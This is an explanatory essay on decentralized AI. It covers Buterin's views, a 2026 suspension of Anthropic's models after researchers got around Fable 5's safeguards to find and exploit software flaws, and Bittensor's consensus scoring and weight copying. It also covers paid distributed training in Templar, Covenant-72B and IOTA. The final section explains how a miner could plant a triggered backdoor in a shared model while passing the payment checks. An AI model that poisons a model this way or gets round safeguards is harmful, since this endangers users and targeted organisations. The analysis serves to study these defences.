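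A month later, Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon on a podcast, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Verdon, who founded Extropic and posts as "Beff Jezos", argued for effective accelerationism (e/acc), which holds that AI should advance as fast as possible. Coinlive reports that Buterin considered it safer to reach AGI in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile and a 400-year delay was unacceptable, but he doubted whether humanity could choose the slower path.

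Although he is cautious about AI, he does not side with everyone who wants to restrain it. Also in March 2026, he distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group to which he had made a huge donation of crypto tokens in 2021. *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026) reports that he thought the group had strayed from the technical plans it originally showed him.

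In late 2026, Vitalik Buterin criticized "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies would gain a decisive lead over less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reports his concern that the plan would make those companies distrust one another. He favored stronger shared defences, split model weights and wider access to open-weight models. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* adds international oversight to the list. His plan thus combines open models with institutions that could limit what people do with them.

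Nielsen likes the vision but finds two gaps in it. Safety tends to be underfunded because the people who provide it capture little of its value, as happened with the makers of Covid vaccines, and Buterin does not explain how to change that. Nielsen also worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that would be easy to make and could destroy civilization. If any exist, he thinks the only sensible protection may be for nobody to discover them, which would be much harder with wide access to powerful AI.

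### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government gave supporters of decentralization an example for their case. On 9 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

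Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

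The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

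The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that the government's role in checking new models was still unsettled, and that OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request.

Zach Pandl, head of research at the crypto investment firm Grayscale, presented decentralized AI as a major opportunity, with Bittensor at its center. BeInCrypto's *Grayscale Named Its Decentralized AI Pick — and Anthropic’s the Reason* reported that Bittensor's token rose nearly 30% over five days. Grayscale's founder, Barry Silbert, also started a Bittensor company and told a conference that combining AI and crypto would be "the next big wave in crypto", according to Fortune (2025). The people recommending Bittensor as the answer therefore stood to profit if others agreed.

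They had a point about reliability. Much as Long had warned, one letter to one company cut off a model for people all over the world, most of whom had no vote in the country that sent the letter. A network of independent machines running its own model would have been harder to shut off. But a Bittensor miner who answered questions by passing them to Fable 5 would have lost access along with everyone else. Anyone who wanted a model that no company could withdraw could already download one. Axios reported that Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivaled Claude Opus 4.8, which people can use without a token.

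Safety is a separate matter, because whether losing access to a model is good or bad depends on what the model would have done. If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension prevented little harm and inconvenienced many people. If the Amazon researchers had instead found a prompt that let anyone use Fable 5 to shut down power grids, Anthropic could have turned the model off the same day, while a network designed to stay available would have kept serving the attackers.

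## Scoring by agreement on Bittensor

A company that trains a model can hire people to grade its answers and replace careless graders. Bittensor leaves the grading to validators who may be anonymous and may secretly own some of the miners they grade. These validators usually have no answer key, and nobody has a way to prove that an output such as a summary is good. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* contrasts this with storage networks, where a cryptographic proof can settle whether a machine still holds a file.

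Bittensor checks validators against one another. Yuma Consensus, the formula that turns their scores into pay, rewards validators for agreeing with those who hold most of the stake. This makes it costly for a small group to inflate the scores of its own miners, but it also lets a validator earn well by copying others' scores without looking at any miner's work.

### From scores to pay

Suppose a subnet has three validators. Ana holds 0.45 of the stake, Ben holds 0.30 and Cleo holds 0.25. They score two miners, and each validator's scores, which Bittensor calls weights, add up to 1. Ana gives the miners (0.4, 0.6), Ben gives them (0.5, 0.5) and Cleo gives them (0.9, 0.1).

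The chain first sets a ceiling for each miner, which is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support. Cleo gave miner 1 a score of 0.9, but she holds only 25% of the stake. Ben gave it 0.5, and he and Cleo together hold 55%, so the ceiling is 0.5. Miner 2's ceiling is also 0.5, because validators with only 45% of the stake support Ana's score of 0.6. The chain then reduces every score above the ceiling to the ceiling, which Bittensor calls clipping, and leaves lower scores unchanged.

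It then multiplies each clipped score by the validator's stake and adds up the results:

- Miner 1: 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.455
- Miner 2: 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.400

The miners are paid in proportion to these totals, so miner 1 gets about 53% and miner 2 gets 47%. Without clipping, Cleo's high score for miner 1 would have raised that miner's share to 55.5%.

Validators earn through bonds, which are claims on the miners' success. A validator's bond in a miner is its stake times its clipped score for that miner, divided by the total across all validators. Ana supplied 0.18 of miner 1's total of 0.455, so she holds 39.6% of the bonds in miner 1. She holds 56.3% of the bonds in miner 2. Her share of the validators' pay is 39.6% of miner 1's 53.2% plus 56.3% of miner 2's 46.8%, or 47.4%.

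| Validator | Stake | Scores posted | Scores after clipping | Share of validators' pay | Pay per unit of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.45 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 | 47.4% | 1.05 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 35.1% | 1.17 |
| Cleo | 0.25 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.70 |

These figures assume that the scores have held steady for some time, because bonds change slowly. Each round typically mixes 10% of the new bond with 90% of the old one, so a change in scores takes seven rounds, or more than eight hours, to have half its effect. Bittensor smooths bonds this way to reward validators who discover a good miner early.

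Once the bonds settle, the arithmetic becomes simple. Add up a validator's scores after clipping and call the total *T*, which Bittensor calls validator trust. Ana's is 0.9, Ben's is 1.0 and Cleo's is 0.6. A validator with stake *S* then receives

*S* × *T* / (the sum of *S* × *T* over all validators).

So validators' pay depends on their stake and how much of their scoring survives the clipping, and the formula doesn't account for whether their scores were right.

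Bittensor describes the cut to Cleo's bonds as slashing, but she keeps all her tokens and loses only pay. A subnet can reduce the cut by lowering a setting called the bonds penalty, which is at its maximum by default. With the penalty off, Ana and Ben would each earn 1.01 per unit of stake for the same scores, and Cleo would earn 0.97. Agreement would then hardly affect pay, but a careless validator would also lose little.

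### What copying does to the scores

Suppose Cleo stops evaluating miners and instead posts the last round's ceilings, (0.5, 0.5). Her share of the validators' pay rises from 17.5% to 26.2%, and she no longer pays for evaluation. She earns 1.05 per unit of stake, compared with 0.94 for Ana, who still evaluates miners.

Cleo's copying also changes what the miners earn. Miner 1's share falls from 53% to 48%, which puts miner 2 ahead. If Cleo had been the only validator to notice that miner 2's answers were worthless, the subnet would now pay the worse miner more, and would also pay Cleo more for not reporting the problem.

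Bittensor relies on the assumption that honest evaluation is the best way to predict what other honest validators will find. Some designs for grading AI models rely on the same idea, including one in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which treats the honest score as a focal point, an answer people choose because each expects the others to choose it. But the paper acknowledges that this is an assumption, and that focal points alone do not make honesty the best strategy. Validators could also easily settle on the previous round's published consensus.

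Widespread copying can make mistakes hard to correct. If copiers hold 30% of the stake and keep repeating the old consensus, validators holding about 71% of the remaining stake must agree to move a miner's ceiling. If copiers hold more than half, the ceiling cannot move. Copiers might instead ignore one another and follow the median of the validators that still do their own evaluations. If copiers held 60% of the stake, evaluating validators with just over 20% of the total would then decide every score. Mentat Minds, a commentator on Bittensor, similarly warned that copying makes it easier for a few evaluators to skew the consensus.

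### How much collusion the formula withstands

Bittensor's guarantee against collusion assumes that honest validators hold most of the stake. Its simulations divided 512 participants, 64 of them validators, into an honest group and a cabal. The honest group scored everyone by the value of their work, while the cabal gave its own miners whatever scores paid best. Bittensor measured whether the honest group could keep its share of the stake as the network issued new tokens.

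The amount of useful work an honest group had to produce to keep its share of the stake depended on how much validators' scores varied. With no variation, a group holding 60% of the stake had to produce 60% of the useful work. When the standard deviation of the scores was 40% of their average, it had to produce 73%. The requirement rises because a cabal's inflated scores look more like ordinary differences of opinion when validators disagree more.

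Bittensor concludes that a cabal with 40% of the stake that produces 30% of the useful work can eventually gain a majority when scores vary that much. It compares this with Bitcoin's 51% attack, in which an attacker needs most of the network's computing power. The cabal still has to do useful work, but Bittensor says scores on its network typically vary by 20% to 40%, so that much variation is not unusual.

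Other settings offer only limited help. The bonds penalty is the rule that makes copying attractive in Cleo's case, but raising it from zero to its maximum only cut the useful work that the honest group needed from 78% to 73%. Requiring 60% of the stake to support a score, instead of 50%, removed all protection for honest groups holding less than 60%, and requiring only 40% let smaller cabals manipulate the scores.

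### Copying as a repeated game

Validators were copying each other's scores before researchers began studying the problem. Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large copiers calculated the stake-weighted median of the published scores and earned more per token than any single honest validator. Copying one trusted validator is easier but pays less, according to Learn Bittensor's *Weight Copying*, because one validator's scores differ from the consensus. New validators have another reason to copy. Taostats' *Weight Copying* notes that they need good returns to attract delegators, whose stake gives them influence.

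The Opentensor Foundation, which developed Bittensor, analyzed the problem in a working paper, *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024). It modeled validation as a game that repeats every round. Each validator decides whether to pay the cost of evaluating the miners, and then what scores to post. Its total payoff is

Σ γᵗ (*D*ₜ − μ*a*ₜ),

where *D*ₜ is its pay in round *t*, μ is the cost of evaluation, *a*ₜ is 1 if it evaluated and 0 if it didn't, and γ makes later rounds count for less.

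In a single round, a validator earns the most by posting the consensus score for each miner. Raising a score up to the consensus increases the validator's bond in that miner, but raising it further does not. Opentensor's proof assumes that one validator's scores do not change what the miners earn. This is reasonable for a small validator but not for Ana, who holds 45% of the stake.

Punishing copiers directly would require identifying them, and Opentensor could not find a satisfactory definition of copying. If two validators' scores rise and fall in the same pattern, each can look like a delayed copy of the other. An honest validator with a slow connection might always post late and look like a copier. Someone could also post many different scores in advance so that everyone else would later appear to be copying.

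Opentensor chose to make copying less profitable instead. It acknowledged that discouraging copying does not ensure that validators evaluate honestly. A validator who stopped copying could still guess, or privately agree on scores with other validators.

### Hiding the scores for a time

Opentensor's main remedy was commit-reveal, which works like a sealed bid. A validator posts a hash, a short code computed from its scores that doesn't reveal them. After a set delay, it publishes the scores, and the chain checks that they produce the same hash. If they don't, the validator's previous scores stand. The validator also includes a new random number in each hash, because otherwise identical scores would always produce the same hash and a copier could recognize them.

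A copier then has to work from old scores. To show how this could hurt the copier, Opentensor modeled miners' performance as being in one of two states, each equally likely every round. A copier using the last round's scores is wrong half the time. If being wrong costs it ε, it loses ε/2 a round on average, so honest evaluation pays better whenever it costs less than ε/2. The proof covers only a single round, and real miners' rankings rarely change this randomly.

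Opentensor therefore tested the idea on about two days of records from 30 subnets in May 2024. It added a simulated validator with 5% of the stake that always posted the latest consensus it could see, and compared its pay per token with that of the median validator. Hiding scores reduced the copier's pay per token below the median on 20 subnets, but no delay Opentensor tried did so on the other ten. Five subnets needed a delay of one round, while two needed 19 rounds, or nearly 23 hours.

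A copier may keep copying even if it earns less than the median validator. If it instead delegated its stake to an honest validator, it would pay an 18% fee, so copying is the better choice unless it earns 82% or less of what the median validator earns. The copier's earnings did not fall that low on any of the 30 subnets. On five subnets where a long delay worked well, it still earned about 95% of the median. Opentensor expected such copiers to survive, though delegators would have a reason to leave them.

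The delay also hurts newcomers. A new miner with a better model has to wait longer for its scores to count and may lose its place in the subnet before they do. On most subnets, a delay of five rounds, or six hours, gave nearly all the benefit, so longer delays mainly added to this harm. Opentensor recommended extending new miners' grace period by the length of the delay.

In a later conference poster, *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, Liu, Yu and Steeves reported that the copier's relative pay fell by between 0% and 11%, depending on the subnet. They added that finding suitable settings for each subnet took a lot of manual experimentation. One of the three authors was Bittensor's founder.

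Bittensor has since made the process more automatic. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates the new version's launch to December 2024. Validators now encrypt their scores with a time lock that opens by itself, and the chain uses the scores only after that.

No version of commit-reveal prevents copying when rankings are stable. If the same miner has been the best for a month, yesterday's scores are nearly as useful to a copier as today's. Learn Bittensor concedes that nothing can prevent copying in this case, and advises subnet owners to design tasks that require miners to keep improving. That advice suits a subnet for weather forecasts better than one where a reliable service should keep ranking first. It could also tempt an owner to change the task more often than customers would like.

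### Rewarding early discovery

In July 2024 Opentensor proposed a second remedy, called consensus-based weights or "liquid alpha", in *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor*. It makes bonds in a miner grow faster while the miner's consensus score is low and slower once the score is high. A validator that spots an improving miner early can therefore build up large bonds in that miner before copiers arrive.

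Opentensor simulated four miners and three validators. Two validators evaluated honestly, and the third copied the consensus five rounds late. When one miner's score jumped by 0.5, liquid alpha reduced the copier's share of pay in the fifth round from 0.0071 to 0.0053. The paper gives this as a 33% reduction, but the drop is about 25% of the original share. With a jump of 0.1, the reduction was only 6%, and from the eighth round onward the copier earned more with liquid alpha than without it.

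When applied to historical data, liquid alpha shortened the time that scores on eight subnets had to stay hidden to make copying less profitable than honest work. On one subnet, that time fell from 15 rounds to seven. But Opentensor excluded from this comparison the subnets where neither remedy worked well enough. Like hiding scores, liquid alpha depends on changes in miners' performance. Once a miner's performance settles, the copier's bonds gradually catch up.

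Liquid alpha now works only on subnets that turn on Yuma3, a newer version of the bond formula. Learn Bittensor explains that the older version could keep paying validators who had once backed a miner but no longer evaluated it, while paying little to those currently doing the work. Yuma3 can adjust bonds at a different speed for each pair of validator and miner.

Yuma3 still favors agreement. Bittensor's *yuma3_enabled* gives an example in which a validator with 80% of the stake gives its whole score to one miner, and a validator with 20% splits its score equally between two. The smaller validator gets 20% of the pay under the old formula and 14.3% under Yuma3. The example leaves out clipping, so actual payments would differ, but it shows that a formula that helps new evaluators in one situation can reduce a dissenter's pay in another.

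### Checking scores without an answer key

Opentensor's working paper recommended hiding scores for tasks where the correct answer eventually becomes known, as with weather forecasts. For tasks such as generating images or summarizing text, it suggested peer prediction, a family of payment rules for getting honest reports when nobody can check the answer.

In one such rule, two validators each score several miners, including some that both of them score. They earn credit when their scores for the same miner match and lose credit when their scores for two different miners match. Validators who gave every miner the same score would match in both comparisons and earn nothing. Validators' scores must still be hidden from one another, since a validator who copied another's entire list would appear to agree for good reasons.

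A different proposal was to add occasional tests with known answers. If a test came up once in 100 rounds, the penalty for failing it would have to be about 100 times what a dishonest group gained in a round. The tests could catch colluding validators, miners and subnet owners, whereas hiding scores cannot stop validators from telling each other what they plan to post. Opentensor left these tests for future work. Learn Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, updated in August 2026, still describes validators' pay in terms of stake and closeness to the consensus.

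### Judging the remedies from outside

In August 2025 the staking firm TrustedStake pledged to support only validators it considered honest, and said the difference in returns between copiers and other validators was "now negligible". TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* credited commit-reveal and Yuma3 for this, both of which were about to become the default for new subnets. TrustedStake needed to attract customers' money, and copiers would still be ahead if the difference in returns were negligible, because they avoid the cost of evaluation.

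Mentat Minds objects on principle to campaigns against copiers. It argues that Bitcoin checks only whether a transaction is valid, not whether it is honest, and that a network gives up this neutrality if it needs someone to decide which validators are good. I think this criticism is right about the long-term goal, but delegators already choose whom to support, and refusing to back a copier is one such choice.

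### Stake, pay and performance on 64 subnets

Lui and Sun did the largest study of how these payments worked in practice. They collected 6,664,830 daily records of 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets, from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. Some of the wallets had been miners on one subnet and validators on another.

On the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. This share ranged from 38% to nearly 100% and was below half on only three subnets. On more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could control a majority of the stake. Rewards were less concentrated, with the top 1% of wallets receiving a median of 24%. Larger and older subnets were generally less concentrated.

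The 90% figure overstates the concentration among validators because it includes miners, who do not need much stake to do their job. Lui and Sun also count 10,000 to 20,000 wallets on some subnets, although a subnet has only 256 places by default, so those totals must include many wallets that had already left. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%, which is still very concentrated for a system that relies on an honest majority of stake.

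Lui and Sun then measured the correlations between stake, reward and performance. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

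They conclude that Bittensor rewards stake much more than quality. The strong link with stake is expected for validators because the formula multiplies their agreement by their stake. Agreement also varies much less than stake, since one validator can easily have a thousand times another's stake but not a thousand times its trust.

The conclusion about miners is harder to support because Lui and Sun measure performance by "trust", a consensus score. Bittensor defines trust as the fraction of a miner's stake-weighted score that survives clipping. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, miner 1 keeps 82% of its score and miner 2 keeps 90%, so miner 2 has higher trust even though it is paid less. A miner that every validator considers mediocre would have perfect trust. The weak correlation therefore shows that agreement about a miner only weakly predicts its pay, not that good work goes unrewarded.

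The link between miners' stake and reward also doesn't prove that more stake leads to higher rewards. Yuma Consensus has no term for a miner's own stake. Higher rewards may instead lead to more stake. Maymin (2026), who co-owns a project on Bittensor, notes in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* that miners and validators often stake their earnings in the same subnet, so successful miners would accumulate more stake.

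Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company, so they had a commercial interest in pointing out Bittensor's weaknesses. Their criticism also applies to FLock's own system, which *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025) describes as paying validators more for having more stake and for scoring close to the stake-weighted consensus.

### Lui and Sun's proposed fixes

Lui and Sun tested three ways to tie miners' pay more closely to trust. A small bonus for trusted miners raised the correlation between trust and reward by at most 0.009, and adjusting the split between miners and validators raised it by about 0.04. Mixing trust directly into miners' rankings raised it by up to 0.36 but almost eliminated the link between stake and reward. But because trust measures agreement, all three would pay miners more for avoiding disputed scores, which would favor miner 2 in the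 example.

To make a takeover harder, Lui and Sun proposed capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. On past data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1% or 2% to about 20%. But the test assumes that large holders would not respond by dividing their stake among several wallets, each below the cap. Registration fees and limited places would make that more expensive, but the cap would still give large holders a reason to pose as several validators.

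### Measurements since the redesign

Lui and Sun's data end the day before Dynamic TAO gave each subnet its own token, so their figures do not describe the current network. They expected the redesign to change how concentrated stake is and called for a new study.

Later evidence is less complete. TAO Daily's *Taoswap Introduces New Subnet Indices to Measure Decentralization in Bittensor* describes an index of how many holders it would take to control more than half of a subnet's stake. One subnet, Bitcast, scored 64, which suggests its ownership was fairly widespread. But TAO Daily described Bitcast as a standout, so it may not be typical. Holders who delegate also do not score miners themselves, and all 64 could delegate to the same validator.

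FlowSniper Research's *The Subnet Hierarchy* compared what 25 large validators earned for their delegators on 128 subnets, using data up to June 2026. On 91% of the subnets, the best return came from one of the same four validators. On the median subnet, the best validator's return was 12% higher than the median validator's. FlowSniper Research, which delegates to one of the four by default, concluded that good validators are good on every subnet.

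An operator could also rank first on almost every subnet by having a good general method for predicting the consensus, because delegators' returns depend on how closely a validator matches the consensus and what fee it charges. It would be surprising if the same few operators were the best judges of nearly all the subnets' tasks, which range from generating images to folding proteins. FlowSniper Research did not measure copying, and its rankings do not show whether a validator evaluates miners well or predicts other validators' scores.

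## Paying strangers to train a model

Validators who grade training have something close to an answer key, which those who grade summaries or images lack. A language model learns by predicting text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. If a miner's contribution lowers the loss on text the miner didn't choose, the miner probably did useful work.

Templar, the Bittensor subnet for shared training, pays miners on this principle. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, describes the payment scheme, called Gauntlet. Templar's team used Gauntlet to train working models with 1.2 billion and, later, 72 billion parameters. But Gauntlet measures only how much a contribution improves the model, and a contribution that improves it can also plant harmful behavior in it.

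### One round of training

Each miner keeps a full copy of the model. During a round, it trains its copy on some text and calculates a pseudo-gradient, which summarizes how that training would change the shared model. In a short window at the end of the round, it puts the pseudo-gradient in online storage that everyone can read. A validator chooses the best ones, and every miner downloads them and updates its copy in the same way:

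θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α Σ *w*ₖΔₖ

Here θ is the model's parameters, Δₖ is miner *k*'s pseudo-gradient, *w*ₖ is its weight in the update, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the 15 top-scoring miners each had a weight of 1/15, and all other miners had a weight of zero.

Miners may depart from the standard training program, and one who finds better settings or uses more text than the program calls for can earn more. A validator therefore has to judge what a miner's update does to the model, since it can't just repeat the miner's calculation and look for the same answer.

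### Scoring an update

The validator measures the model's loss on a random sample of training text, applies the miner's update on its own, and measures the loss again:

LossScore = *L*(θ, *D*) − *L*(θ − βΔ, *D*)

*L* is the loss, *D* is the sample, and β is a step somewhat smaller than the learning rate, because one miner's update is noisier than the average of 15 updates. If the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.98, the miner scores 0.02. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score.

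These scores vary between rounds even when a miner changes nothing, and the validators could test only five miners per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the miners tested in the same round against one another and feeds the results into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. In a simulation, a miner that trained on twice as much text as the standard program soon outranked one that followed the standard program, and a miner whose model was three rounds out of date fell in the rankings.

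### Copying and duplicate accounts

Since the pseudo-gradients are public, a miner could submit a copy of someone else's and get the same loss score without doing any work. One person could also register ten times and send the same update from every account.

To prevent both, Gauntlet assigns each miner its own portion of the training text every round. The validator tests the update on that portion as well as on random text. A miner that really trained on its portion should usually improve the model more there than elsewhere. The validator keeps a running score, μ, of how often this happens:

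μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

The sign is +1 if the difference is positive and −1 if it is negative, and γ sets how slowly μ changes. An honest miner's μ climbs toward 1. If γ were 0.9, a newcomer that passed ten comparisons in a row would reach 0.65. A copier's update has no connection to its assigned text, so each comparison is equally likely to give +1 or −1, and μ stays near 0. Ten accounts that submit one identical update have the same problem, because the update can match only one account's assigned text.

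The comparison ignores how large the difference is, so a miner might pass by mixing a copied update with a little training on its assigned text. Gauntlet can show that a miner did some of its work, but it is weaker evidence that the miner did all of it.

### Falling out of step

An update is useful only if the miner started from the current version of the model. To check this, each miner sends two values from every tensor (block of parameters) in its copy, and the validator compares them with its own:

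SyncScore = (1 / α*N*) Σ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(miner)|

*N* is the number of values sent. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each round moved every parameter up or down by α, so dividing the average gap by α shows roughly how many steps apart the two copies are. If α were 0.0004 and the values differed by 0.002 on average, the score would be 5. A miner fails if its score exceeds 3.

A miner also fails if it sends nothing, misses the window or uses the wrong format. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row leave about 24% of the original score. These checks take little compute, so validators can run them on many more miners than they can test for loss. They always check the 15 miners whose updates count.

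### Squaring the payout

A miner's overall score is its loss rating multiplied by μ, so it needs both a useful update and evidence that it did its own work. Gauntlet then subtracts the lowest miner's score and squares the result:

share of pay = (score − lowest score)² / Σ (score − lowest score)²

Suppose one miner scores 10 above the minimum and ten others each score 1 above it. Squaring these margins gives the first miner 100 points and the other ten 10 points between them, so the first collects 91% of the pay. Without squaring, it would collect half. This gives a person with ten graphics chips a reason to run one strong miner instead of ten weak ones.

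Squaring discourages duplicate accounts only if each duplicate scores worse than a single combined miner would. Ten copies of an excellent update would each earn a high payout, so the test on assigned text matters more. Squaring also increases the advantage of people who can afford a lot of hardware.

### Oversized updates

A saboteur could send a pseudo-gradient with values so large that it would dominate the average of 15 updates. Gauntlet rescales every update to the same size before averaging. It then keeps only the direction in which each parameter should move, which limits the size of the final step. Lidin and colleagues found that rescaling greatly reduced the damage from faulty miners and did not slow training in a simulation where everyone cooperated.

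Lidin and colleagues acknowledged two remaining dangers. A miner could act maliciously without the scoring detecting it, or send a single bad update before its score falls. Rescaling helps only with the second. The scheme also depended heavily on the validator with the most stake, which supplied the list of 15 miners and the copy of the model that newcomers started from. They thought later versions could decentralize both jobs.

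### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Templar's first full test lasted 20,000 rounds, and anyone could join without approval. Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting model with a conventionally trained model of the same size. The two models scored within half a point of each other on three benchmarks of common sense and elementary science.

The Templar model learned faster during the first half of training. Lidin and colleagues took this as a sign that the payments had motivated miners to process more text or tune their settings. But they could only estimate how much text the miners used, at 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words, not crypto tokens), while the conventional run used 120 billion. The comparison is good evidence that paid strangers can train a model, but it doesn't show that they did so efficiently. It is also weak evidence about sabotage, since the simulations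 of the rating system included a slow miner but no deliberate attacker.

### Covenant-72B

The larger model came from much the same team under a new name, Covenant AI, which has since left Bittensor. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that miners trained the model on about 1.1 trillion text tokens. The training took roughly 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations by the usual rule of thumb.

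The main technical obstacle was bandwidth. A data centre can move a model's updates between chips very quickly, but these miners used ordinary internet connections. Each miner trained for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, before sharing an update. It then divided its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits, compared with 131,072 bits for all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each, a compression of slightly more than 146-fold. The miner kept what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's update. Sharing took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time training.

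Anyone could join, but the team expected each miner to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centres. On average, 24.4 miners were active at a time and 16.9 contributed to each update, out of a maximum of 20. At least 70 different accounts contributed over the run. Training this way is far more open than using a company's own cluster, though few people own a suitable machine.

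The team also continued to direct the run. It lengthened the training schedule because fewer miners took part than it needed, and reduced the size of the shared steps when progress stalled near the end. The team alone did the final fine-tuning, which turned the model into a chatbot.

Lidin and colleagues compared the model, before fine-tuning, with two models of similar size that other groups had trained in data centres:

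| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 (65B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the other tests cover science and common sense. Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven. Its lead on MMLU came from the last 1% or so of training, when the team switched from general web text to a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. It scored 62.5 before the switch. Still, Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B on nearly twice as much text, so coming this close is an achievement. Earlier shared-training runs with approved contributors scored much lower on MMLU (32.7 for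 INTELLECT-1 and 24.2 for an early version of Consilience), but both models were smaller.

Covenant-72B is a weak model by the standards of 2026. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in July 2023. Given five worked examples, Covenant's chatbot scored 67.4 on MMLU, while OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.4 under the same conditions in March 2023. The chatbot solved 26.3% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions that the leading models had nearly mastered by 2025. Covenant-72B shows that a permissionless network can train a large model, but users have little reason to choose it over the Chinese open-weight models that, according to Axios, rivaled Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

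### Hoarding models, and the IOTA redesign

On Macrocosmos's subnet for training models, each miner at first trained a whole model alone, and the miner with the best model received the rewards. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that this competition produced models with up to 14 billion parameters but encouraged miners to hoard them.

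Hoarding makes sense under that rule. Suppose a miner has the best published model and privately trains a better one. It already collects the full reward, so publishing the new model would earn it nothing extra and would give rivals a better starting point. The miner does best to wait until someone catches up, so the subnet's measured progress lags behind what its miners can do. Under Gauntlet, an update is valuable only for the current version of the model, so a miner that saves one for later wastes its work.

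IOTA, the redesign that Macrocosmos planned to launch in June 2025, removes the temptation in another way. It divides one model into groups of layers and gives each miner only one group, so no miner has a finished model to hoard or needs a machine that can hold all of it. Text enters at the first group, and each miner passes its results to the next. A central program called the orchestrator assigns the layers and decides when miners should combine their work. Miners earn a fixed amount for each piece of training they complete, and that credit expires after a set time.

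In exchange, miners in IOTA lose the freedom that Gauntlet allows. A validator picks a miner at random and repeats part of its work without warning. The results must be very similar, so a miner that invented a better training method would fail the check. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that, for now, miners can't improve the algorithm under this design.

They also proposed sending text through random combinations of miners and recording the loss each time. A miner whose combinations keep producing a high loss is probably cheating or faulty. They left this method out of the first release. They demonstrated it with a toy model of 25 miners, in which they assumed that a malicious miner would raise the loss by 10%.

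### Useful updates with hidden behavior

A careful saboteur could poison the model without raising the loss. Suppose a miner trains on its assigned text but mixes in documents that teach the model to sabotage one bank's code, as in the earlier example. Researchers call this a backdoor, and the bank's name is its trigger. The validator tests the update on ordinary text, which almost never names the bank. The loss falls, and it falls more on the assigned text than on random text. The update is also the normal size, so the miner passes every check in Gauntlet and gets paid.

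Averaging limited each miner in the Covenant run to about a seventeenth of a typical update, but this may protect the model less than it seems to, because diluting poison with clean text works less well than people used to think. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 100 poisoned documents were too few, but about 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

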